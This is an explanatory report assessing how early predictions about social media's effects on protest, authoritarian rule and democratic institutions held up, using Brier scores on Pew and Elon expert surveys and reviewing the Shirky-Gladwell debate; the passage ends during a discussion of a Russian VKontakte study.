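# Early Forecasts of Social Media's Political Effects and How They Held Up

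## What was being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Social media are online services on which people publish posts and follow and share what others publish. Between about 2009 and 2013, while the largest of these services were spreading across the world, many scholars, journalists, officials and technologists predicted how they would affect protest, dictatorships and the way citizens of democracies argue with one another. Enough years have passed to check these predictions, but doing so is hard because few came with a date or a number, and because a prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to the ones its author gave.

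### Facebook, Twitter and what people expected of them

Most of the predictions concerned Facebook and Twitter. Facebook (2009) announced in December of that year that it had more than 350 million users. Four years later the company, now called Meta, counted 1.23 billion monthly users. Twitter was much smaller, and the early counts are rough. The web-traffic firm Comscore recorded 44.5 million visitors to Twitter's website in June 2009, excluding people who reached Twitter through other applications. Twitter averaged 241 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2013, according to the German broadcaster DW. Its growth was fastest just when the political predictions began. Monthly visitors rose from about 2 million in December 2008 to over 17 million in May 2009, according to Comscore figures cited by Pew Research Center (2009).

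Facebook users mostly saw posts from friends, who had each agreed to the connection, and software already chose which posts came first. eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage* quotes the company's October 2009 explanation that its News Feed picked stories by how many friends had liked or commented on them and how likely the user was to interact with them. A separate Live Feed showed what was happening at that moment. Twitter limited posts to 140 characters and displayed them newest first. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2013), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, Twitter stressed that anyone could follow anyone without being followed back. This made it useful for reaching strangers, including journalists. The prospectus also cites a survey in which 44 per cent of Americans heard about tweets through other media almost every day, when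 Twitter had about 49 million monthly users in the United States. Far more people heard about tweets in the media than used Twitter, which may partly explain why commentators thought it so important.

Recent events also gave forecasters reasons for their predictions. Many observers credited Barack Obama's 2008 presidential victory to his campaign's use of social media. Protests followed in Moldova and Iran in 2009 and in Tunisia and Egypt from the end of 2010, and commentators repeatedly called them social media revolts. Gayo-Avello (2015), who reviewed the research in *Social Media, Democracy, and Democratization*, thought Obama's victory owed more to the candidate, the message, the staff and the ability to mobilise voters than to social media.

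Another argument did not depend on any single event. In *The unpredictability of politics in the age of social media*, the political scientist Helen Margetts argued that when joining in takes a few seconds and little effort, more people do it, and occasionally a very large number do so at once, without a leader.

The hope that online networks would spread democracy predates social media. Ess (2018) recalls in *Democracy and the Internet* that in the late 1980s and early 1990s, scholars and the wider public expected the new networks to inevitably "democratise" the world. James Curran, a professor of communications at Goldsmiths in London, collected similar predictions in openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, including that the internet would empower the weak everywhere and bring down autocrats.

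By 2011 opinion had settled into three broad camps. The hopeful, such as the American writer Clay Shirky, held that easier communication among large groups would strengthen citizens against their governments. The sceptics, such as the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, doubted that online connections could support risky political action and expected no large effect. The alarmed expected large harm, either because dictators would exploit social media, as the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov argued, or because personalised feeds would cut citizens off from one another. People moved between the camps, and Morozov had once believed that the internet would undermine authoritarian rule.

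### What makes a prediction scoreable

Most of these opinions are too vague to mark right or wrong. An older example is the Republican politician Vern Ehlers's 1995 prediction that the internet would create "a community of informed, interacting, and tolerant world citizens". Ehlers gave no deadline, so a defender can always reply that the community is still to come. He also did not say how anyone would measure tolerance, or whether the claim covered the whole world or only the rich countries where most people would soon be online.

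Here is an invented forecast, dated January 2010, that could be scored: "At the end of 2019, Freedom House will rate as Free at least five of the countries that it rates as Not Free today." Freedom House is an American organisation that grades every country each year on political rights and civil liberties. The forecast has everything a scorer needs: the date it was made, a time horizon of ten years (the span between that date and the date being forecast), a named group of countries, and a result that anyone can look up.

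A claim about what Facebook will do "in dictatorships" covers China, where the government restricted access to the site and the company estimated its share of internet users at close to zero in its *Amendment No. 4 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2012). If the forecaster has not named the countries, readers who favor the claim will cite Tunisia, readers who doubt it will cite China, and both will think the evidence supports them.

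The invented forecast is an outcome forecast, which predicts that something will happen but gives no reason. Most of the famous claims about social media were effect forecasts, which predict that one thing will cause another. To check an effect forecast, researchers need to know what would have happened (the counterfactual) without the supposed cause. They cannot observe this directly, so they have to estimate it, for example by comparing places that had the cause with similar places that did not.

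Suppose a commentator had predicted in 2010 that the spread of Facebook would lead to mass uprisings against Arab governments within two years. The uprisings began within months, so the commentator would have been right about the outcome but, by Curran's account, wrong about the cause. Curran listed the six countries with serious uprisings (Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Bahrain, Syria and Yemen) and found that only Bahrain was among the top five Arab countries for Facebook and internet use. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were far better connected than most of the six, but their governments faced no comparable revolt. Curran attributed the uprisings to high youth unemployment, rising food prices, resentment of crony capitalism and authoritarian rule, and a history of strikes and protests going back to the 1980s.

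The comparison rules out the idea that more Facebook simply means more revolt, but it is crude. The well-connected Gulf states were also rich, and their rulers could afford to spend money to prevent unrest. Facebook could still have sped up a revolt in a country where conditions already favored one. The optimistic scholars in Gayo-Avello's review made this weaker claim, that social media did not cause the uprisings but made them easier and faster.

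A forecast that a service would help protesters can also be correct even if fewer protests succeed. The service may help a little while governments become much better at crushing protest for other reasons. A count of fallen dictators alone therefore cannot confirm or refute a forecast of the service's effect.

### Four questions for each claim

Curran's essay was an earlier audit of the same kind, covering the internet as a whole. He sorted the forecasts of the 1990s into predictions of prosperity, global understanding, democracy and better journalism, and looked for evidence on whether they had come true. Against the hope of global understanding, he noted that only 30 per cent of the world's people were online in 2011, that only about 15 per cent understood English, the nearest thing to a shared online language, and that racist groups were using the same global reach to build their own networks.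 He gave democracy the least space, and his main test of it was the Arab uprisings. He thought the errors all arose because forecasters had reasoned directly from the properties of the technology (cheap, fast, global, supposedly uncontrollable) to its consequences, and had left out the society that would use it.

He concluded that the predictions had mostly failed. The evidence he gathered is more mixed, and asking four separate questions about each claim makes it clearer.

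- Direction: did things move the way the forecaster said? The internet did add to economic output, as the enthusiasts for a "New Economy" had promised.
- Size: did they move about as far? Here the same enthusiasts did badly. Curran cites a Harvard Business School estimate that the advertising-supported internet contributed about 2 per cent of American GDP in 2008, or perhaps 3 per cent with indirect effects. The forecasts had spoken of an explosion of growth.
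- Mechanism: did it happen in the way the forecaster described? Many writers expected amateurs and bloggers to take power from the old news organisations. American newsrooms did shrink, losing 26 per cent of their journalists between 2000 and 2009, but chiefly because advertising had moved elsewhere. The old organisations, meanwhile, went on to own most of the leading news websites.
- Timing: did it happen when the forecaster said, or when readers could fairly have expected it? Curran judged that the internet had not so far revolutionised shopping, since online sales made up only 7 per cent of British sales in 2007. He added that the share would almost certainly grow, and it has, by a great deal. A prediction that he could fairly mark as unfulfilled looks much better now.

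A claim can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest, so a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" would hide the difference. Direction is the easiest to get right by luck, since there are only two or three possible outcomes. Mechanism is the hardest to establish afterwards, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the proposed cause.

Audits of other forecasts give some idea of what to expect. *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002) looked back at predictions about communication technology, starting with the work of Ithiel de Sola Pool, who died in 1984 and had foreseen many of the inventions of the century's end. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) scored old predictions statement by statement. The 38 about sensing, command and electronic warfare had a mean accuracy of 0.87, against 0.65 for the 43 about weapons,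 protection and vehicles. It cites an earlier study that found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The suggested reason is that computing had long, steady trends of rising power and falling cost, which forecasters could extend.

Those are forecasts of what machines will be able to do. No such trend line existed for what protesters, censors and voters would do with Facebook, so a good record with the first kind of forecast is weak evidence of skill with the second.

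### Scoring a stated probability

In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed an exact way to score forecasts stated as probabilities. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says fifty-fifty scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

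Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both think the same ten claims about the coming decade are likely. Anna gives each claim 95 per cent and Ben gives each 70 per cent. Seven of the ten come true. Anna scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 on each of the seven and (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 on each of the three failures, an average of 0.2725. Ben scores 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the three, an average of 0.21. A lower score is better, so Ben did better than Anna, who did slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by giving every claim 50 per cent.

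A little algebra shows where the gap comes from. If a share q of the claims comes true and a forecaster gives every claim the probability p, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the same for everyone who gives one probability throughout, and with q = 0.7 it equals 0.21. The first term is the penalty for misplaced confidence, which is zero for Ben and 0.0625 for Anna. For the same reason, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they really believe.

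Hardly any of the commentators of 2009 to 2013 stated a probability. The expert surveys that Pew and Elon University ran come closest, and the Brier score is of some use for those, but not for columns, books and speeches. A columnist who writes that the internet "will" bring down dictators has literally claimed a probability of 1, but few people write or read columns that way. The score also needs an agreed result, and the results of effect forecasts are often disputed. In those cases the forecasts have to be assessed in words, using the four questions.

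### Which predictions to count

The main danger in auditing old forecasts is that people remember only the striking ones. Quartz, for example, looks back at the mid-1990s through figures such as Bill Gates, with his "wallet PC", and Clifford Stoll, who was sceptical of the internet. Such lists cannot show how well the forecasters of the 1990s did as a group, because they leave out the many duller predictions. If five of a hundred bold guesses turn out right, the period looks prescient in a list of those five and foolish in a list of the five worst. Curran's review has the same weakness. He gave no rule for choosing his examples, and some were easy targets, such as the 1999 *Wired* article that promised readers they would all soon be millionaires.

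Remembered forecasts also leave out the events that nobody predicted. Margetts began her essay by asking why no one had predicted the Arab Spring, and why each later wave of protest, from Occupy to the protests in Brazil and Turkey, surprised political commentators. A forecast that was never made can't be scored, though failing to foresee an event is surely an error too.

The following sections therefore examine claims that meet three conditions. They were written down at the time, so there is no need to rely on later recollections. Other writers cited them widely, which makes them a fair sample of what a well-informed reader of the day would have read. And they come from all three camps, so that the hopeful are not blamed for everyone's mistakes.

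The second condition brings back some of the old bias, because people cite striking claims. It also favours authors who wrote in English for American and British readers, and leaves out forecasts that officials made in private. The expert surveys partly correct these problems, because they recorded the answers of hundreds of people whether or not anyone ever quoted them.

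## The expert surveys that put numbers on the future

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, and Elon University in North Carolina surveyed experts about what the internet would do to society. They ran twelve rounds from 2004 onwards, four of which asked about the year 2020, according to Elon's retrospective, *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020). Because the questions had a deadline and the answers were given as percentages, a Brier score can be calculated for each question, though it doesn't suit these surveys well.

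### How Pew and Elon asked

Most of the political questions come from a round that ran from 2 December 2009 to 11 January 2010. Janna Quitney Anderson led the project at Elon and Lee Rainie at Pew, and they describe it in *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010). They gave 895 people ten "tension pairs", each made up of two opposite statements about the world in 2020. Respondents had to pick the likelier statement and could then explain their choice in writing. The written answers were the main purpose. The instructions said that respondents would probably struggle with the choices and might find some impossible, and that the researchers hoped this would prompt them to write more.

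The team found its experts by searching documents from 1990 to 1995 for people who had made predictions about the internet, and by picking others for their positions in companies, government and universities. More people joined through Pew's mailing list, Twitter and Facebook. Of the 895 respondents, 371 were regular participants whom the team counted as experts, and the reports give their answers in a separate column. Clay Shirky took part, as did Rebecca MacKinnon, who later described Chinese censorship as "networked authoritarianism".

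Researchers call this an expert canvassing, an opt-in survey of invited experts that does not represent any wider population and so has no margin of error. Half of the respondents had been online since 1992 or earlier. Fifteen per cent were research scientists and 14 per cent were business leaders or entrepreneurs, while only 2 per cent were legislators, politicians or lawyers. Most of them therefore probably knew more about networks than about governments, although several questions were about governments. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, called them a "largely pro-technology group".

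Another problem is that respondents had to choose one of two statements and could not tick "both" or "neither". Many chose one and then wrote that they expected a bit of each, or something else entirely. Most of the statements combine several claims, so one part can come true while another fails.

### Why 72 per cent of experts is not a 72 per cent chance

The best-known political result is that 72 per cent of respondents expected online cooperation to make institutions more responsive, while 26 per cent chose the opposite and 2 per cent did not answer. Among those who answered, the share expecting more responsive institutions was 72/98, or 0.735. Treated as a probability, that share would have a Brier score of 0.07 if the statement proved true and 0.54 (0.735²) if it proved false, more than twice the 0.25 of a coin toss.

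But the percentage is the share of respondents who picked a statement, which can be very far from the probability that the statement will come true. If all 895 respondents had thought a statement had a 60 per cent chance of coming true, all of them would have picked it, and the result would have been 100 per cent.

It is possible to work out how much the share leaves open. Someone who picks a statement as the likelier of two presumably gives it at least a 50 per cent chance, and someone who picks the rival gives it at most 50 per cent. With 73.5 per cent picking the statement, the average probability in the group could have been as low as

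0.735 × 0.5 + 0.265 × 0 = 0.37

or as high as

0.735 × 1 + 0.265 × 0.5 = 0.87.

If the statement proved false, the score for that average could be anything from 0.13 to 0.75, because the survey did not record how confident people were. Some members of the majority may have been nearly certain and others barely leaning. These bounds also assume that people voted for what they expected, but some said they had voted for what they hoped.

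The scores below treat the share as a probability because it is the only number available. They show how heavily the group leaned to the right or wrong side, but give little information about how confident any one expert was.

### More responsive institutions

Under the hopeful statement, online cooperation would produce "significantly more efficient and responsive governments, business, non-profits, and other mainstream institutions". Under the rival statement, these institutions would mostly keep their twentieth-century ways of dealing with citizens and customers. The hopeful statement is an effect forecast because it requires online cooperation to be the cause, and it is broad because it covers four kinds of institution.

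Respondents were more cautious in their written answers than in their votes. Many who chose the hopeful statement doubted that much would change by 2020, and most expected businesses to change well before governments. Michael Nelson, a former White House technology specialist, reasoned that a customer can leave a bank, but a car owner has to deal with the motor vehicle department whatever the service is like. Matthew Allen, who taught internet studies at Curtin University in Australia, thought institutions would use their power to shape the technology to suit themselves, and that any change would take longer than ten years.

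There is little direct evidence on the outcome. Elon University asserted in 2020 that government responsiveness had risen in most countries, but gave no figures, and added that most Americans doubted that their elected officials were responsive. Trust is easier to track. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2025) found in September that 17 per cent of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 22 per cent a year earlier. That is one of the lowest readings since pollsters first asked the question in 1958.

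A government office can answer letters faster even as voters lose trust in the politicians who run it, and Americans' trust in government had been low for decades before Facebook existed. Still, if Washington had become "significantly" more responsive, one would expect at least some citizens to have noticed. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council, who had predicted an even larger transformation, told Elon University in November 2020 that he was surprised by how slowly it had happened and that it would need another ten years.

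The forecast is best judged false for governments by 2020. For businesses it is more arguable, and a generous scorer might award half marks overall. Setting the result at 0.5 would give the experts a Brier score of (0.735 − 0.5)² = 0.06 but, oddly, would give a perfect zero to the person who said fifty-fifty about everything. It seems better to call the statement false and record a score of 0.54, though this verdict is the least secure of the five.

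### Few restrictions, and anonymity

The next question was about the "end-to-end principle", the idea that a network should only carry data and leave decisions about its use to the computers at either end. Sixty-one per cent expected the internet to stay mostly that way, with most disputes settled "in favor of a minimum number of restrictions". Thirty-three per cent expected intermediaries to win the right to manage information and people's access to it. Some of the 61 per cent noted that their answer was a hope.

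Events in China had already made some respondents doubtful. Howard Rheingold, who had written several well-known books about online life, took what he called a "rare (for me) pessimistic position" because of China and Iran. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, expected states to try to exert more control but thought the changes would be relatively small. On 12 January 2010, the day after the survey closed, Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search results.

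By 2020 the part about restrictions looked wrong. The human-rights group Access Now counted 213 deliberate internet shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019, more than in previous years. David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's early architects, told Elon University in 2020 that Russia and China were trying to build national versions of the internet and that many smaller countries wanted to do the same. The trend has continued, and Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022.

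In the majority's favor, the network's basic design has survived, and most data still crosses most borders without anyone's permission. But intermediaries gained a great deal of control over what people can reach. The respondents who worried about this wrote mostly about telephone and cable companies and copyright owners. Some of the most important gatekeepers turned out to be Apple and Google, whose app stores control what most people can easily install on their phones.

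With the prediction judged false, the majority's share of 61/94, or 0.649, gives a Brier score of 0.42, where lower is better. The 371 regular experts favoured the wrong answer by a wider margin, 63 per cent to 29, which gives a score of 0.47.

The respondents did better on anonymity. Fifty-five per cent expected that people would still find it "relatively easy" in 2020 to post, communicate and browse "without publicly disclosing who they are", while 41 per cent expected fingerprint, DNA or retina scans to control access to most online activity. No such system of scans had arrived by 2020, and in most countries anybody could still open a Twitter account under an invented name. China is the large exception, because its 2017 cybersecurity law requires online services to check their users' real identities. If the majority forecast is judged true, its share of those who chose either option (55/96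 = 0.573) gives a Brier score of 0.18.

The majority's forecast looks much better because of the word "publicly." Larry Masinter, a scientist at Adobe, wrote at the time that users might still feel anonymous while companies that depend on advertising had an enormous incentive to identify them. If anonymity also meant that the company could not tell who you are, the majority would have done much worse. Newer laws also make the forecast look less safe than it did in 2020. Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social networks since December 2025. Such checks do not reveal anyone's name to the public, but they push more people towards proving something about themselves before they can take part.

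### Technology firms and authoritarian governments

In the autumn of 2011, Pew and Elon asked about the behaviour of technology companies, and they published the answers in July 2012. Anderson explained in Elon University's *The 2012 Survey* (2012) that the team wrote the question with the Arab Spring and Chinese censorship in mind. By the time people answered it, the news was about the Occupy protests and a San Francisco Bay Area transit agency that had cut off mobile phone service to prevent a demonstration.

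In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Corporate Responsibility*, 51 per cent of 1,021 respondents chose the hopeful statement, that companies based in democracies "will be expected to abide by a set of norms" that protect citizens from their own governments. Under this statement, a Western telecommunications firm could not block or monitor protesters for a dictator "without significant penalties in other markets". Another 39 per cent chose the rival statement, that firms would have made their products less useful to dissidents and would earn significant income by filtering their services for authoritarian governments. A significant number of those who chose the hopeful statement wrote that they expected the other one.

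The starting point was discouraging. Bloomberg had reported that Western companies sold surveillance systems to Iran, Syria, Bahrain and Tunisia, and the *Wall Street Journal* had found similar sales to Libya and China. Chris Smith, a Republican congressman, had proposed requiring companies listed in the United States to report on their human-rights checks and banning American firms from selling censorship technology to repressive governments, but neither proposal became law.

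What companies did over the following years varied by company, by country and by year:

- Google stopped censoring its Chinese search service in March 2010 by sending users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, and lost most of its Chinese search business. In 2018 journalists discovered that it was working on a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Google dropped the project after its own employees and members of Congress protested.
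- Apple removed many virtual private networks, programs that let users get round censorship, from its Chinese app store in 2017. In October 2019 it removed HKmap.live, which protesters in Hong Kong used to follow the movements of the police. Apple said that people had used the app to target officers. In 2024 it took WhatsApp and Threads out of the Chinese store on the government's orders.
- In Russia, both companies removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny in September 2021, as a parliamentary election began. The Russian government had threatened the companies with penalties and their local staff with prosecution.

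In favor of the hopeful statement, a norm of some sort did exist. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to Apple to object to the removal of HKmap.live, and the protests over Dragonfly worked. But the forecast included "significant penalties in other markets", and Apple suffered none for its decisions in China, Hong Kong or Russia. The clearest example of a penalty came after the deadline and involved a different kind of company. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO Group, an Israeli firm whose spyware foreign governments had used against journalists and activists.

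So the hopeful statement was false, and the forecast of 51/90 = 0.567 scores 0.32. The rival statement was not true either. Apple earned a fortune in China by selling phones and taking a cut of app sales, and it complied with the censors to keep doing so, but it was not paid to censor. Elon University also concluded in 2020 that neither scenario had come about.

Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors over every possible result, so scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). When neither statement comes true, and "neither" is counted as a third result with no votes, the group scores 0.567² + 0.433² + 1² = 1.51. Somebody who split evenly between the two statements would score 1.50. Both scores are very poor, mostly because the questionnaire did not let respondents choose "neither".

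Some respondents gave the right answer in their written comments, which the vote tally did not capture. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd predicted that most companies would claim to be doing everything possible to protect citizens while making countless concessions. "They will work with some governments and not with others," she wrote. Her prediction describes the record of Apple and Google better than either of the statements respondents could choose.

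### The hopeful scenario that experts rejected

These experts did not accept every optimistic prediction. In the 2007–08 round, Pew and Elon used a different format, in which people agreed or disagreed with a single statement. One statement, recorded in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, began "Social tolerance has advanced significantly due in great part to the Internet" and went on to predict less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes by 2020. Of the 578 experts, 56 per cent mostly disagreed and 32 per cent mostly agreed. The split was almost the same among all 1,196 respondents.

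Their reasons hold up well. Philip Lu, a research manager at Wells Fargo, wrote that the networks that connected everybody else would also connect isolated extremists to each other. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, saw little evidence that watching one's enemies from a distance makes people less hostile. Shirky, whom readers usually consider an optimist, expected the internet to strengthen people's loyalty to their own group and so split large multi-ethnic states.

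American hate crime figures support the majority. The FBI recorded 7,624 incidents in 2007. The Justice Department's *2020 hate crimes statistics* lists 8,263 for 2020, 949 more than in 2019, even though 452 fewer police agencies sent in reports. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the count reached 11,679 in 2024 and fell to 10,881 in 2025. These figures cover only crimes that police recorded as motivated by bias, so part of any change may come from victims reporting more or officers classifying cases differently. They are also a narrow measure of tolerance. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had disagreed with the statement, pointed out in 2020 that acceptance of gay marriage had spread through the United States very quickly while neo-fascist groups were growing.

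Violence is a less reliable test, because the result depends on the year. The FBI put the American murder rate at 5.4 per 100,000 people in 2008 and 4.4 in 2014. It jumped to 6.6 in 2020, then fell to 4.1 in 2025, level with the lowest rate since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. Violence had declined as the optimists hoped if measured in 2014 or 2025, but the statement named 2020, one of the worst years of the period.

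Treating the 32 per cent who agreed as a forecast gives a probability of 32/88 = 0.364 and a score of 0.13, the best of the five. The wording partly explains this result. The statement described a significant advance, with the internet as a major cause, that would be visible in several measures at once, which is a lot to expect in any twelve-year period. Respondents could also just disagree, so sceptics did not have to endorse an opposite scenario that they also found implausible.

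### The five scores together

| Statement about 2020 | Chose it (%) | Rejected it (%) | Share of those who answered | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online cooperation makes institutions more responsive | 72 | 26 | 0.735 | False, arguably | 0.54 |
| Few restrictions on information | 61 | 33 | 0.649 | Mostly false | 0.42 |
| Anonymity survives | 55 | 41 | 0.573 | Mostly true | 0.18 |
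| Norms bind technology firms | 51 | 39 | 0.567 | False | 0.32 |
| The internet advances tolerance (2007–08) | 32 | 56 | 0.364 | False | 0.13 |

The average is 0.32, worse than the coin toss. The four questions from 2009 to 2011 average 0.37. On all four, the majority chose the more attractive future, which came about only in the question on anonymity.

With only five questions, however, one debatable verdict can overturn the result. If a scorer decided that institutions had become significantly more responsive, the score on that question would fall from 0.54 to 0.07 and the average of the five to 0.23, slightly better than a coin flip. The experts' record as a group therefore depends heavily on how one reads a vague sentence about responsiveness. Long experience of the internet does not seem to have helped, since the regular experts answered much as everyone else did wherever the reports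 list them separately.

### Elon's own look-back

Elon published its review on 28 December 2020, shortly before the forecasts' deadline. It chose eight predictions from the four rounds, described what had happened since, and interviewed nine of the original respondents. Most forecasters do less to review their old predictions, and the interviews are valuable because those who had been wrong discussed their mistakes openly.

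It has weaknesses as an audit. The organisations that ran the surveys also judged the forecasts, in prose and without scores. Elon University gave no rule for choosing the eight, and left out the questions about restrictions and anonymity. The majority had done badly on one of these and fairly well on the other. Some interviewees appear because they had been right. Elon introduced the consultant Stowe Boyd as one of those who "accurately saw" how closely companies and governments would work together. Boyd had predicted a fragmented web governed by different principles in different regions, but one good forecast chosen afterwards doesn't show how accurate the other thousand respondents were.

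The review also reports some of the original results wrongly. Its summary says that 51 per cent of experts thought technology firms "would protect users from government interference", a much stronger claim than that the world would expect firms to follow certain norms. It says 34 per cent chose the opposing scenario, but the 2012 report gives 39. It also switches between samples, using the regular experts' figure on whether the internet would enhance intelligence (81 per cent, against 76 for everyone) but the whole sample's figure on responsiveness (72 per cent, against 71 for the regular experts).

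The most consequential mistake is the date the summary gives for the 72 per cent result. It places the result in the 2005–06 survey, while the detailed section correctly gives 2009–10, which matches the fieldwork dates in the original report. In the winter of 2005–06 Twitter did not exist and Facebook was still mainly for students, so anyone who believes the summary will think the experts were looking fourteen years ahead at a technology they had barely seen. They were actually looking ten years ahead from 2009–10, and Facebook had 350 million users by then, which makes their forecasting error harder to excuse.

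## Would social media help protesters bring down governments?

Between 2009 and 2011, people argued more about whether social media would help crowds overthrow their rulers than about any other prediction, but the Pew and Elon surveys did not ask about it. The argument took place mostly in magazines, and two essays shaped it. Malcolm Gladwell argued in *The New Yorker* in October 2010 that online networks could not produce serious political change. Clay Shirky replied in the *Foreign Affairs* issue dated January 2011, the month Tunisia's president fled the country.

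### Shirky: cheap coordination and shared awareness

Shirky (2011) argued in *The Political Power of Social Media* that cheap messages help loose groups of citizens narrow the gap with armies, companies and governments, which act together easily because some people give orders and others follow them. With such messages, a crowd can agree on a time and place without managers. His example was Manila in January 2001, when allies of President Joseph Estrada set aside key evidence at his impeachment trial and Filipinos forwarded a text message that named a street and told people to wear black. They sent close to seven million texts that week, more than a million people came, and Estrada was out of office within days. Shirky counted text messages and e-mail as social media, so his claim covers more than Facebook and Twitter.

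He then turned to "shared awareness", in which each member of a group understands the situation and also understands that everyone else does. Before the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, corruption in China's building trade was an open secret. After badly built schools collapsed on their pupils, parents posted evidence of the damage and of their own protests, and the corruption became public knowledge that officials had to answer for. He added that rulers who censor or cut off networks lose business and anger citizens who weren't angry before.

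Shirky wrote that the potential of social media lay in change "measured in years and decades rather than weeks or months", because successful protests come at the end of a long process of building civil society. From the few statistical studies then available, he concluded that digital tools "probably do not hurt in the short run" and could help later, mostly in countries where public opinion already limited the government. He also listed failures, including Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Thailand in 2010. He was more careful than his reputation suggests, but his forecast is harder to assess because he set no deadline for the later benefits.

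### Gladwell: strong ties and hierarchy

Gladwell (2010), in *Small Change*, argued that people take serious risks alongside those with whom they have close relationships, which sociologists call strong ties. The four black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 were roommates and school friends who had talked about the idea for almost a month. Gladwell also cited the sociologist Doug McAdam's work on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. McAdam found that the volunteers who stayed and those who dropped out both believed in the cause, but those who stayed were far more likely to have close friends who were also going.

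He added that Facebook and Twitter consist mainly of weak ties to acquaintances and strangers. These ties spread information well and increase participation by requiring very little of people. For example, the 1,282,339 members of the Save Darfur Coalition's Facebook page had given an average of nine cents each, or about $115,000 in total.

Gladwell also thought that a movement needs a hierarchy to defeat a powerful opponent. He argued that networks have no leaders who can set a strategy, settle quarrels or stop one reckless member from discrediting everyone. His example was Martin Luther King, who went into Birmingham with a budget of a million dollars, a hundred full-time staff and a plan in stages.

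One of his own examples fits this last step badly. He described the East German opposition of 1989 as several hundred groups of about a dozen members each, with little contact between them. The members were close friends, as he says, but nobody directed the groups, and the government still fell.

The two men disagreed less than their readers assumed. Shirky thought the complaint about effortless clicking was "correct but not central", because uncommitted people on Facebook do not prevent committed people from using it. The remaining questions are whether the tools get more people onto the street when protest is dangerous, and whether the crowds they gather can win.

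### Iran, Egypt and the bolder claims

Others made much stronger claims than Shirky did. In June 2009, as Iranians protested against a disputed election, the US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so the site would stay up. Mark Pfeifle, a former national-security adviser, wanted Twitter nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize and wrote that Iranians would not have felt confident enough to stand up for freedom without it. The journalist Golnaz Esfandiari, whom Gladwell quotes, answered that there had been no Twitter revolution inside Iran. She argued that Western reporters had been reading English-language tweets, and that few had asked why Iranians organising a march would write in English.

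Shirky conceded some points in a debate with Evgeny Morozov published in April 2010, *Digital Power and Its Discontents* (Morozov and Shirky, 2010). Morozov doubted that lively online campaigning had turned into coordination on the streets of Tehran. Shirky agreed that the protests looked more like outbursts than planned events, though he credited digital tools with making women more prominent in them. He also accepted that hierarchical groups can act decisively in ways that loose crowds can't, six months before Gladwell made the point famous. The Iranian government crushed the movement, so the claims about Iran were wrong about the outcome and, judging by Esfandiari's reporting, the mechanism as well.

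Philip Howard, an American communications scholar, made the boldest academic claim in *The Digital Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2010). He argued that new technology does not cause democratic revolutions, but that democracy in the Muslim world could no longer emerge without it. According to Mays and Groshek's *A Time-Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Emerging Media Diffusion, 1994–2014* (2017), his reason was that the internet creates new spaces for political discussion. After the Arab uprisings, Howard and Muzammil Hussain acknowledged the region's long history of activism, but wrote that the countries with the most dramatic protests were among the best connected in the region. That is hard to accept given Curran's ranking, in which Bahrain was the only one of the six in the top five.

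Egypt supported the enthusiasts' view better than Iran did. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, ran a Facebook page called We Are All Khaled Said, named after a young man whom police had beaten to death, and it became one of the main places where young Egyptians organised. Zuckerman recounts in *Six or Seven Things Social Media Can Do For Democracy* that the Tunisian government kept journalists out of the town where that country's protests began. Residents posted videos on Facebook, and Tunisians abroad passed them to Al Jazeera, which broadcast them across Tunisia.

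Seymour (2019), in *We are witnessing the end of the "Twitter Revolution"*, pointed out that most participants in these uprisings had no access to social media, and judged text messages and face-to-face meetings more useful to them. Egypt's crowds kept growing after the government cut off the internet on 28 January 2011. Gladwell wrote on 2 February that the protesters' use of new media was surely the "least interesting fact" about them, since people with a grievance always find ways to communicate. Hosni Mubarak resigned nine days later, but this does not settle the matter, because Gladwell had denied only that Facebook had much to do with the uprising, not that Egyptians could overthrow a president.

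### Do the tools bring more people onto the street?

Large, young, well-educated cities have more social media users and also protest more, so simply comparing cities would attribute the effects of size, age and education to social media. The best studies use an accident, unrelated to politics, that gave some places more access than others. Economists call this an instrument.

Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, describe one such accident in Russia. Pavel Durov founded the social network VKontakte (VK) in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so the earliest users were mostly his fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's five-year cohort had more VK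 users in 2011. Cities that sent more students a few years earlier or later did not, which suggests that the cause was contact with Durov's cohort rather than some general trait of the cities.

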